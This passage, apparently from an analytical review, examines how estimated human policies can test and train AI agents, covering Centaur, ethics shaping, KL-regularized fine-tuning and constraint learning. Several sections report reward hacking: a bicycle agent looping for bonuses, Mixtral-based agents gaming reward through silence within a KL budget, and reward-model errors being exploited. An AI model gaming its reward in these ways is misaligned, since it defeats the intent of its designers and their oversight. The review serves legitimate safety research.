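Centaur seems to reproduce both the average and the spread of human behaviour. In one decision task, people use one of two strategies or a mixture of both, and simulated runs of Centaur showed the same range. This matters for an oracle because a model that captured only the typical participant would leave out the four shoppers who knelt.

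But Psych-101 is not ordinary human data, because its participants knew they were in experiments and most of them did learning and decision tasks, such as finding out which of several slot machines pays best. Binz and colleagues say that social psychology still has to be added, that participants come mostly from rich Western countries, and that the collection leaves out experiments that do not fit into text.

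In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) questioned whether Centaur understands the tasks at all. They tested it on the four tasks where it predicts people best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when Liu and Ding removed the instructions. It also did so when they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J", which it did not follow. On two of the tasks, it beat those models even when the text contained only the participant's earlier choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a participant tends to repeat the previous answer.

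However, Centaur predicted people best when given the full text, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026) and added that four tasks are not enough to refute the whole approach. He still thought the critics had shifted the burden of proof.

Oh and Gobet followed up with a broader test of fourteen smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. Across 27 experiments, they kept the participant's choices and the layout of the text, but hid what the participant had seen and the result of each choice. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Earlier choices alone therefore cannot explain the models' accuracy, at least in these experiments.

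An oracle would be especially vulnerable to the kind of shortcut that Liu and Ding suspected. A participant in a slot-machine experiment makes dozens of choices, and the early ones help to predict the later ones, but a shopper who finds an injured person usually makes only one, so the oracle would have no earlier choices to predict from.

Oh and Gobet's results also suggest what data a human policy needs. On new participants in familiar experiments, their models performed almost equally well, and one with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion. Each doubling of the number of participants helped less than the last. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the models differed widely, and only three of the fourteen did better than the best model without the extra training. So if a tester already has recordings of thousands of people queueing and giving way, recording thousands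 more will do little to improve the estimate of how people treat an injured stranger. Recording different kinds of situation would help more.

### The rewording experiment

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models work in unfamiliar moral situations in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Earlier research had found that people's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios had a 0.95 correlation with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the correlation was so high because the scenarios resembled the model's training data.

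The researchers took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. For example, a person cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became a person cutting it off "to shave him". They recruited 400 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 374 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, the newer GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Centaur rated both sets.

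On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, at 0.97 to 0.99. On the reworded ones, the correlation fell to 0.64 for Llama, 0.61 for Centaur, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.46 for GPT-3.5. The rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini.

In some scenarios, changing a detail shifted people's ratings far more than GPT-4o-mini's. People gave an average of 2.60 to working on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted, while GPT-4o-mini gave 3.86 and 3.81. For the elder's beard, people's ratings went from −2.94 to 0.48, and GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82.

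The evidence is weaker against Centaur than against the GPT models. In one test, ratings before and after rewording had a correlation of 0.54 for people and 0.83 for Centaur, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But in a second analysis, rewording affected Centaur and people differently (p = 0.003). Training on 10.7 million human choices seems to have made little difference to Centaur's moral ratings, since they were very similar to the original Llama's.

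Many of the new scenarios were also bizarre, such as closing a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in. People disagreed more about them, and failures on them may be weak evidence about everyday conduct. The models are also old, and a newer one may well account for the changed words. But an oracle has to handle such small differences. People would respond quite differently to an injured person on the floor and a child playing there, even though camera images of the two may be nearly identical.

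Centaur's developers came closest to replying in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), for which Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. Centaur predicted people better than the model it was built on in tasks outside its training data, with an average effect size of 0.28, which researchers usually call small. This result supports the claim that Centaur generalises to new experiments but doesn't address the reworded moral scenarios.

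The same paper gives a reason to doubt that better language models will solve the problem by themselves. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, made models worse at predicting people in all three model families that Binz and colleagues tested. The decline was larger in newer generations of one family, Qwen, even though the underlying text predictors were getting better. Binz and colleagues suggest that this happens because post-training pushes models toward correct answers, while people make mistakes. Telling the model a participant's age, gender, nationality and education barely improved its predictions for individuals.

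For ethical behaviour, the estimate may also be too flattering. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but described whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. A later paper, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), reuses these ratings.

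Both papers study judgments of character, not predictions of what people would do. If models' predictions are similarly favourable, they will overestimate how many shoppers stop. The majority assumption would then appear to hold because of this bias, and a tester could not use the predictions to check it.

Schröder and colleagues cite the more general objection that researchers have to check a model's answers against human data, and no longer need the model once they have that data. This objection is too strong for a tester, who could check the model on a few hundred well-recorded situations and then use it for thousands of similar ones. But it applies to the injured shopper, for whom there are hardly any records to check the model against.

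## Training an agent with the human policy: ethics shaping

Ethics shaping turns even a rough estimate of a human policy into rewards for a learning agent. Wu and Lin kept the agent's ordinary task reward and added a second reward, H(s,a), after each action. H(s,a) is negative if the agent tends to take that action but people almost never do, positive if people almost always take it but the agent tends to neglect it, and zero otherwise.

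### The shaping rule

The agent keeps a running estimate, Q(s,a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. The software converts these estimates into probabilities, written Pr_Q(a|s), with higher probabilities for actions that promise more reward. It then compares them with the human policy by calculating the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over all the actions in the state:

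D = Σ Pr_Q(a|s) · ln(Pr_Q(a|s) / Pr_H(a|s))

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It is large when the agent often does something that people hardly ever do. The rule is then:

- H(s,a) = −c_n · D if Pr_Q(a|s) > Pr_H(a|s) and Pr_H(a|s) < τ_n
- H(s,a) = +c_p · D if Pr_Q(a|s) < Pr_H(a|s) and Pr_H(a|s) > τ_p
- H(s,a) = 0 otherwise

The designer chooses all four constants. The threshold τ_n is close to zero and the threshold τ_p is high, while c_n and c_p set the sizes of the penalty and the bonus. Wu and Lin give cutting in line and hurting people as examples for the first line, and helping somebody who is severely injured as an example for the second.

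Suppose 99% of people stop for an injured person and 1% walk on, and an untrained robot does each half the time. The divergence is

D = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95 and both scales set to 10, the robot loses 16.1 points for driving on and gains 16.1 for stopping. This difference of about 32 points is slightly larger than the 30 points that the shopping robot loses by stopping for 30 seconds, so training now favours stopping.

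But the gap shrinks as the robot improves. When it stops 90% of the time, the divergence is only 0.144 and the gap is 2.9 points. The time saved by driving on is worth more than that, so training makes the robot stop less often. To keep it stopping 90% of the time, the designer would need scales of about 100. Wu and Lin tried different scales and reported the best performance. But to choose among scales, a designer needs a way to recognise good behaviour, which the human policy was supposed to provide.

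The size of the penalty also depends on how the designer estimated the human policy. If six of ten shoppers call staff and four kneel, Wu and Lin's formula puts kneeling below the threshold. A robot equally likely to do either would then be penalised for kneeling, with a divergence of 2.25. If sixty of a hundred shoppers called staff and forty knelt, the divergence would be 28.7, even though the proportions are the same. The simple frequency estimate would give a divergence of 0.02 and no penalty in both cases.

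The frequency estimate instead makes the divergence infinite if nobody in the records walked on, because Pr_H is then zero for that action. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes a related failure in robots that learn from demonstrations. As the variation in the demonstrated behaviour approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, which can cause numerical problems in states far from the demonstrations.

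The thresholds apply to one action, but the divergence covers all of them, so harmless differences can inflate a penalty. For example, suppose a robot calls staff 90% of the time, drives on 10% of the time and almost never kneels to help. If 99% of people call staff and 1% walk on, the divergence is 0.14. If the same 99% are split evenly between calling staff and kneeling, it is 0.77. The robot helps equally often in both cases, but its penalty for driving on is about five times as large in the second because many people help by kneeling instead.

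### Three simulated tasks

Wu and Lin tested the rule in three small simulations. In each, they compared an agent trained with ethics shaping to one trained with the same learning algorithm, SARSA, on the task reward alone. After every step, SARSA updates its estimate Q(s,a) using the reward just received and its estimate for the next action.

In Grab a Milk, a robot starts in one corner of a 10-by-10 grid and must fetch milk from the opposite corner. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach it. The grid contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it, but neither changes the task reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes, each with 18 steps, and training on the task reward alone doesn't favor the ones that avoid the quiet babies.

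The agent with ethics shaping crossed fewer quiet babies and helped more crying ones, on average over 1,000 training runs. Over 150 runs, the extra rewards did not noticeably slow its learning of the route.

In Driving and Avoiding, the agent drives faster than all the other cars on a multi-lane road where injured cats sometimes lie. It can go straight or move one lane left or right. It loses 20 points for a collision and earns half a point for going straight, but there is no penalty for hitting a cat. Wu and Lin meant the cats to stand for other vulnerable road users too, such as people injured in an accident. Over 150 runs, the agent with ethics shaping hit far fewer cats on average than the ordinary agent. The two agents did not differ significantly in total reward or number of collisions.

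Driving and Rescuing replaces the cats with elderly people who have dementia and are stranded in traffic. The agent rescues them by driving through their positions, which takes no time in the simulation. This task is harder because the agent can avoid a cat in several ways, but only one lane leads to the person. In the 150 runs, the agent with ethics shaping rescued many more people than the agent without it and had about the same number of collisions, but its total reward was slightly lower.

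These results show that the rule can change an agent's behaviour without ruining its performance on the task. But they are weak evidence about real people, since Wu and Lin wrote the rules behind the "human" data. In Grab a Milk, the random walkers avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones, each with probability 0.95. In Driving and Avoiding, the "human" data came from a rule to spare the cats first and avoid collisions second. Many real drivers would reject that order, since a collision can injure the people in both cars.

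The experiments test whether the agent learns a norm that is present in the data, not whether records of real behaviour contain that norm. The two driving tasks show this clearly, because the same rule taught one agent to steer away from figures on the road and the other to steer into them. If the simulated walkers had stepped on quiet babies with probability 0.95, ethics shaping would have rewarded the robot for doing the same.

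If a tester judges an agent against the human policy used to train it, a pass shows only that the training worked. If the records behind the policy were bad, the agent and the oracle would share the fault. To learn anything about the agent's ethics, the tester would need at least separate records, and preferably a different kind of evidence.

The comparison agent was also easy to beat, since its reward did not depend on babies or cats. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers in the field generally compare an ethical agent with one that was not designed to be ethical. A designer choosing a method would want to know whether ethics shaping does better than adding a few hand-written penalties or copying the human policy directly.

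The robot in Grab a Milk learned only which squares to avoid, because its state was just its position on the grid. The human policy recorded what people did on each square but did not represent the babies. If the babies had moved after the data were collected, the penalties would still have applied to the same squares.

### Helping more babies than people did

Wu and Lin reported that their agent helped more babies than the simulated people had, and concluded that ethics shaping can outperform human policies at positive acts such as saving people. This is plausible because reinforcement learning passes the value of a later reward back to the steps that lead to it. The simulated people reacted to a crying baby only when it was on the next square. The agent received a bonus for the same reaction, so it could learn to detour towards a baby several squares away, which none of the simulated people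 had planned to do.

This is an advantage over copying, and it would also hold for real records. If people usually help a lost child when they meet one, a robot trained with ethics shaping might choose a route through the aisles where lost children tend to be.

But the humans the agent outperformed walked at random, whereas real shoppers plan ahead, cross the road to help and remember where they heard a child crying. Doing more of a good act is not always better either. A robot that seeks out elderly customers to collect bonuses for helping them may become a nuisance to those who want to shop in peace. The records would not reveal the point at which help becomes unwelcome, because they show only how people respond when they meet somebody.

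### Bonuses that change the best policy

Reward shaping is an old technique that adds rewards to speed up learning, and it can go wrong. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with an extra reward that seemed reasonable. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win.

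Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to prevent this. The designer gives every state a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 10 beside the injured person and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 1. The robot earns 10 points for arriving and loses 10 for leaving, so going back and forth earns nothing. More generally, the potentials of all the states along the way cancel, and only those of the first and last remain. With the usual convention that the potential is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy in some environments,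 unless one makes further assumptions about them.

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that some descriptions overstate the result. Single steps in a loop can still earn a positive reward, but the discounted total of the step rewards does not depend on the policy.

Ethics shaping does not have this form. Its bonus depends on the action and on the agent's current policy, and leaving the injured person does not cancel it, so the theorem does not rule out loops. In Grab a Milk, the rule treated a first and a second visit to a crying baby the same way, because the state recorded only the robot's position.

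The danger is limited because the bonus shrinks as the robot takes the action more often, and disappears once the robot takes it as often as people do. The robot in Grab a Milk also still learned to reach the milk about as quickly as the ordinary one, which would be unlikely if it had been circling the babies. A designer could also give the bonus only once per person. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), repeated bonuses favour longer runs because they add up, and one-time bonuses avoid this, although they can still change which run the agent prefers.

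Ethics shaping, however, is meant to change the best policy. The best policy under the shopping robot's task reward is to drive past the injured person, and a potential-based bonus would not change that. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a navigation example in which an agent can reach its goal or die in lava. Under a potential, both outcomes receive the same total shaping reward, so only the task reward separates them. This property is good when the task reward is right, but Wu and Lin were dealing with task rewards that leave out something important.

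*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews another approach, in which Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept that the best policy has to change and try to control how. They give the agent separate task and ethical objectives, then combine these into a single reward that gives the ethical one priority. Ethics shaping doesn't guarantee this priority, because the designer sets c_n and c_p by trial and error and the signal keeps changing with the agent's policy. But Rodriguez-Soto's method requires someone to write an ethical objective first, which Wu and Lin hoped to avoid.

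### When norms change

In *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, Rémy Chaput, Olivier Boissier and Mathieu Guillermin objected instead that norms change, so an agent trained on old data would probably need a new dataset and have to learn again from scratch. They also doubted that the records show ethical conduct, since people drive too fast and act out of spite or jealousy.

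Wu and Lin had suggested an answer to the first point but did not test it. The software could keep a queue of recent records for each state and drop the oldest when a new one arrives. The human policy would then reflect current behaviour, and the penalty for breaking a norm would disappear once people stopped following that norm.

A queue works best for things people do every day. In the supermarket where about twelve shoppers a year come upon an injured person, replacing a queue of 100 records would take more than eight years. The robot's rewards would also change abruptly, because Wu and Lin's estimator treats even a narrow majority as near-certainty. If a 51-to-49 split between two actions became 49 to 51, the robot would start losing points for the action it had been rewarded for.

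Chaput and colleagues designed algorithms that adapt when the reward function changes, and tested them on simulated households sharing electricity. The new reward function still has to come from a person or a set of records.

### Keeping a language model close to human text

A close relative of ethics shaping is much more widely used. A language model that has only learned to predict text is an imitation of human writers. In post-training, developers use reinforcement learning to make its responses more useful, often with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. If they maximised that reward alone, the language model might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to maximise

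expected reward − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy being trained, π_ref is a reference policy such as the model before reinforcement learning, D is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Unlike ethics shaping, this penalty has no thresholds and never turns into a bonus. It discourages every departure from the reference, including departures from habits. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

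In the shopping robot example, a lower β makes the robot much more likely to drive on. Suppose the reference is the group in which 1% of people walk on, and driving on saves the robot 30 points. Under the best policy, the robot drives on 2.7% of the time with β = 30, 17% with β = 10, and 80% with β = 5. If the reference probability were exactly zero, the robot would never drive on, whatever the reward.

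The penalty is also lopsided. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that it punishes a model for producing what the reference would rarely produce, but not for dropping some of the reference's acceptable behaviour. If 60% of people call staff and 40% kneel, a robot that always calls staff would incur a divergence of only 0.51, compared with 4.6 for a robot that always drives on when 1% of people do.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (December 2025) still called the penalty ubiquitous in this kind of training and noted that few researchers had studied its practical effects. Some developers had dropped it when training models to reason. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without it for a model that handles images and text. The model without the penalty learned reasoning faster at first but later got worse, and it scored lower on general tests throughout.

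Other methods keep the penalty but update the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty can come to dominate long training runs until the model hardly changes, and that periodically replacing the reference with a recent version of the model lets it improve again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, in training on human preferences, such resets worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

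Resets make sense for performance, but after a reset, training no longer keeps the agent close to human behaviour. Suppose the designer trains the shopping robot with β = 10 until it drives on in 17% of cases, then makes that robot the new reference and trains again. The robot drives on in 80% of cases after the second round and 99% after the third. Each robot stays fairly close to the previous one, but the calculation no longer includes the people, who almost always stop.

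### How the penalty can fail

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even a fixed reference may not hold a capable agent back, because the reference is only a model of people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.5% to allow for uncertainty. An agent that matches the model perfectly also takes that action 0.5% of the time, and its penalty is zero even though its divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

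Even a model that has learned well must keep such probabilities for situations it has never seen. Suppose no supermarket in the records has ever flooded, so two theories fit the records equally well. One is that shoppers always help injured people, and the other is that they help until the first flood and afterwards do whatever earns the most reward. A careful learner gives the first more weight because it is simpler, but cannot rule out the second. If the second takes ten more bits to write as a computer program, its weight stays at about 1/1,024 of the first's, however many days without a flood the learner observes.

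An agent trained for reward can exploit this. If it adopts with certainty a pattern that the reference gives a probability of p, its divergence from the reference rises by ln(1/p), about 7 in this case. This increase happens only once, because the reference then gives a high probability to the pattern continuing. Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that once something unprecedented happens, some policy can get nearly the highest possible reward with a divergence that depends on how simply one can describe the event and the goal, not on how well the people in the data behaved. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and they showed that this happens extremely slowly.

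The theorem is about an ideal learner that considers every computable theory, which no real system does, so the researchers ran a small experiment with Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, whose replies Mixtral also wrote. It earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. The researchers limited the total divergence in each conversation to 10 or 20 instead of adding a penalty.

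The agents with a budget of 20 learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and the scoring software rated the student's empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward each time. The first few empty turns used much of the agents' budget, but staying silent after that used little. Agents with a budget of 10 tried the same strategy and succeeded some of the time. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-budget agents in 89% of cases and to the 10-budget agents in 85%.

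A budget of 10 lets an agent adopt a pattern that would occur in about one in 22,000 conversations under the reference. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agents stayed within their budget but moved much further than that from how real people behave. The experiment was small, with three agents at the higher budget and four at the lower, one of which the researchers discarded because it had not learned to earn much reward. It also confirmed only part of the argument. The theory relies on a pattern being simple because it earns a high reward, and although silence is simple, that was not the reason.

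The researchers propose a more cautious model of people, which keeps several plausible theories and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three theories put the chance that a person walks on at 50%, 2% and 0%, the cautious model uses 0%. The theories put the chance of stopping at 50%, 98% and 100%, so the model uses 50%. The agent asks a human for help with the remaining 50% probability. As long as the true account of people's behaviour is among the theories, staying close to this model restricts the agent at least as much as staying close to people's actual behaviour would. Requests for help also become rarer over time. But nobody knew how to compute such a model at a practical scale, and the researchers were reluctant to endorse a handful of networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

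The penalty can also fail when the reference is perfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers rewards that are occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose people do something once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. An agent that does it 1% of the time gains 10 points on average while diverging from the reference by only 0.08, so a moderate β would not stop it.

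Later work found a further problem, in the training itself. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a model can improve much on its reference only if the penalty is weak, but that a weak penalty lets the probability of the best responses collapse before it starts to pull the model back. In *ARMOR*'s experiments, a very strong penalty prevented instability but also stopped progress. These results are mainly about whether training succeeds, so they neither confirm nor refute Cohen and colleagues' argument about unprecedented events, but they make it harder to answer that argument by simply increasing β.

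Ethics shaping will routinely encounter events with no precedent in the human data, because the situations a designer forgets are likely to be rarely recorded too. In these cases, it applies both the thresholds and the divergence to a guess about human behaviour as if it were an observation.

### Steering an agent at run time

A designer can also adjust the agent's choices while it runs, without changing its training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, did this with agents that play text-based games. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 such games in which annotators labelled the available choices for harms such as killing, stealing and deception.

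The researchers trained an agent to score points in each of ten games. Separately, they trained classifiers to recognise each kind of harm from the text, with an average accuracy of 89%. During play, they mixed two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_attribute(a)

P_RL comes from the agent trained to score points, and P_attribute favours actions that the classifier labels harmless. With α = 0 the agent plays as trained, and with α = 1 only P_attribute determines its actions. The experiments also included, for comparison, an agent with an "artificial conscience" from earlier work, which subtracts a penalty for harmful actions during training.

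| Agent | Game points (% of maximum) | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasised that steering reduced violations by 62 points without retraining, and to a lower level than the artificial conscience did. But at α = 0.5 the steered agent lost almost half its score and was about as harmful as a random agent. At α = 1 it played no better than the random agent. The artificial conscience achieved nearly the same reduction and lost 7% of the score, so on these figures training offered a much better trade-off. Steering looks better for particular harms. At α = 1, the agent steered away from killing scored 50 for that harm, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience.

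Killing and physical harm tended to fall together, but deception and spying often rose as they fell, probably because the games offer lying as the alternative to murder.

When the researchers used the same control to steer agents with an artificial conscience towards harm, violations rose again, and deception, killing and intended harm came close to the level of the agent trained only for points. They presented the ability to re-steer an agent as useful when the original training had aimed at the wrong values. But anyone who can change the classifier's settings can also undo much of the ethical training.

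The classifiers learned from people's judgements of fictional choices, but a designer could instead use a human policy estimated from ordinary conduct. This would answer part of Chaput and colleagues' objection, because the designer could replace the human policy without retraining the robot. However, mixing the two policies gives the designer only coarse control. If the shopping robot drives on with probability 0.95 and people do so with probability 0.01, equal weights still leave it driving past the injured person 48% of the time. To bring that below 5%, the human policy would need about 96% of the weight, and the robot would then also shop much as the average passer-by does.

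Steering also lacks the planning that helped the robot in Grab a Milk, because it changes the choice at each step but not the agent's estimates of future reward. A steered robot might comfort a crying baby on the next square, but it would have no reason to cross the room to reach one.

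## Separating ethical norms from habits and goals

If a month of supermarket footage shows no customer entering the storeroom or pushing a child out of the way, the frequency estimate of Pr_H is zero for both actions. The estimate therefore gives a tester no reason to treat a robot that enters the storeroom differently from one that pushes a child.

Pushing a child is wrong, but customers could have several reasons for staying out of the storeroom. A sign may reserve it for staff, the door may be locked, or customers may want nothing in it or never think of going in. Only the sign would make it wrong for a robot to go in and fetch a carton of milk. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several explanations predict the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which one is right. Even a year of footage could show no customer pushing a child or entering the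 storeroom.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) also describes how hard it is to tell from someone's behaviour whether they are obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both.

### Data from people with different goals

Wu and Lin required the human data to come from people with diverse objectives, which they expected to minimise "non-ethical biases". If every recorded customer wanted only bread, none would enter the dairy aisle, and entering it would look as forbidden as pushing a child. If some customers wanted milk, they would enter the dairy aisle but still not push a child, so only pushing a child would look forbidden.

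This works only if each goal is common enough. Suppose one customer in 50 wants pet food, and only those customers turn into the pet-food aisle. Pr_H for turning there is 0.02, so with a penalty threshold of 0.05, ethics shaping would penalise a robot sent to buy pet food. The designer could avoid this by lowering the threshold to 0.01, unless 2% of customers also pushed past children. The two actions would then have the same frequency, and no threshold could separate them.

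Wu and Lin's experiments did not test whether variety solves the problem, because the random walkers in Grab a Milk had no goals to average out.

### What people gave up

How often people behave a certain way doesn't show what they stood to gain by acting differently. A customer who has no use for the storeroom loses nothing by staying out, while a customer in a hurry who waits behind a slow child loses time.

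*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses a shoplifting example to show why separating norms from goals matters. A trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the customer, and a thief who is caught loses the equivalent of $100. If the chance of being caught is 10%, stealing is worth $50 on average and buying only $30. A customer who pays gives up $20, which suggests that they are following some rule against stealing. If the chance is 40%, stealing is worth only $20, and the customer could be paying out of prudence alone, even though footage of the purchase would look the same.

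Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assumed that the observer knows what each person is trying to minimise, such as the distance walked, and that people do this well. In that case, any shorter route that a person could have taken but didn't must break a rule the observer does not know about.

For example, a customer might walk 40 metres from the bread to the milk when a route through the storeroom would be only 15 metres. The observer can infer that something on the shorter route is off limits. If the storeroom is a dead end, nobody's shortest route goes through it, so the observer can't learn whether it is off limits.

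Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden area. Each square may be allowed or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden areas. The table shows how many remained after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Consistent with the routes taken | Also consistent with the cheaper routes not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
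| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration could have narrowed the three possibilities to one, because two squares were still in doubt and every more efficient route that crossed one of them also crossed the other.

The researchers also proved that an observer can be certain only about the outer edge of a forbidden area, which is one step deep. Any route through the middle has to cross the edge first, so people would take the same detours if only the edge were forbidden. Customers' detours could show that the storeroom doorway is off limits, but not whether the shelves behind it are too.

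People do not take perfect routes, so for human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues gave each better route a probability of being forbidden. They treated any route more than 10% better than the driver's own as certainly forbidden. For smaller improvements, the probability was proportional to the improvement, so a route 5% better was forbidden with probability 0.5. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

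### One constraint for many tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, extended the approach to problems with far too many routes to search. They give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. For each task, their algorithm needs the reward function and recordings of an expert. It looks for a single constraint c(s,a), which charges the agent for forbidden actions, by repeating these steps:

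1. For each task, train an agent to earn as much reward as possible while obeying the current constraint.
2. Compare what the agents did with what the experts did.
3. Choose a new constraint that charges the agents from all rounds so far as much as possible, but does not charge the experts on any task.

The third step adjusts the constraint c to maximize the sum of J(π,c) − J(π_E,c) over the agents, where J(π,c) is the total penalty that a policy π collects under c and π_E is the expert's policy for the same task. An added term keeps the constraint from changing too abruptly. At the end, the researchers keep the constraint that does best on held-out recordings.

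In the supermarket, the first agent sent for bread might push a child aside to save five seconds. The recorded customers never did this, so the next constraint penalises it, and the next agent waits for the child to move.

With only one task, the algorithm tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. For example, customers who want bread never enter the dairy aisle, but some agents will, because they try many things during training. A constraint can therefore penalize entering the aisle without penalizing any of those customers. Adding customers who want milk rules out that constraint, but the penalty for pushing children remains because no group of customers pushes them.

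Knowing the rewards also helps distinguish rare actions that people avoid from those that few people have reason to take. In the pet food example, nearly everyone who wanted pet food went to get it, whereas most people who could have saved time by pushing a child did not. The two actions are equally common overall, but an agent trained on the rewards would buy pet food about as often as customers do and push children much more often than customers do. The observer has to allow for the few who do push, because if a constraint must hold in every recording, a single offender makes the action look permitted. Gaurav and colleagues therefore learn constraints that need to hold only on average, such as a mean of at most three units of energy per trip.

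Kim and colleagues first tested their algorithm on single tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to obey a speed limit or stay out of an area. After ten rounds, the error in the learned constraint was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for the area. An adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. Kim and colleagues had to adapt it because the original sampling was impractical for such long tasks. They also made the problem easier by restricting their algorithm to linear functions of the robot's speed or position.

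The test with several tasks used a maze whose walls the robot could walk through, with a penalty of one point per step. The algorithm was not given the walls' locations and had to infer them from recordings of experts on ten tasks, each with a different goal. When it used only one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate network for each task and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered approximately the right walls, and the agents matched the experts' reward and violations after the first round.

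This is better evidence for the value of variety than Wu and Lin's simulations, because the algorithm had to distinguish walls from places that an expert had no reason to visit. But the experts were programs trained to obey the walls, so they showed no habits, ignorance or bad behaviour that the algorithm could have mistaken for a rule.

Kim and colleagues' proof that a constraint can be identified exactly requires as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action, which is 400 for Wu and Lin's 10-by-10 grid with four moves. Each expert must also be optimal and must give up some reward because of the constraint. Kim and colleagues considered these requirements too strong and proved a weaker result: if tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, enough of them yield a constraint that works well on average for new tasks from the same distribution. This result is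 of little use to a tester who cares about an injured person on the floor, because such situations contribute little to the average.

A bigger obstacle to using the method on ordinary human data is that the observer has to know everyone's goals. A camera shows a customer turning left but not what is on their shopping list. The observer could guess the goal from the route, but would then have to infer both the goal and the constraint from the same route, which is the original identification problem. Kim and colleagues discuss an alternative by David Lindner and others that does not require knowing the goals, but it treats all behaviour missing from the recordings as unsafe.

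### Imagined alternatives and chosen tasks

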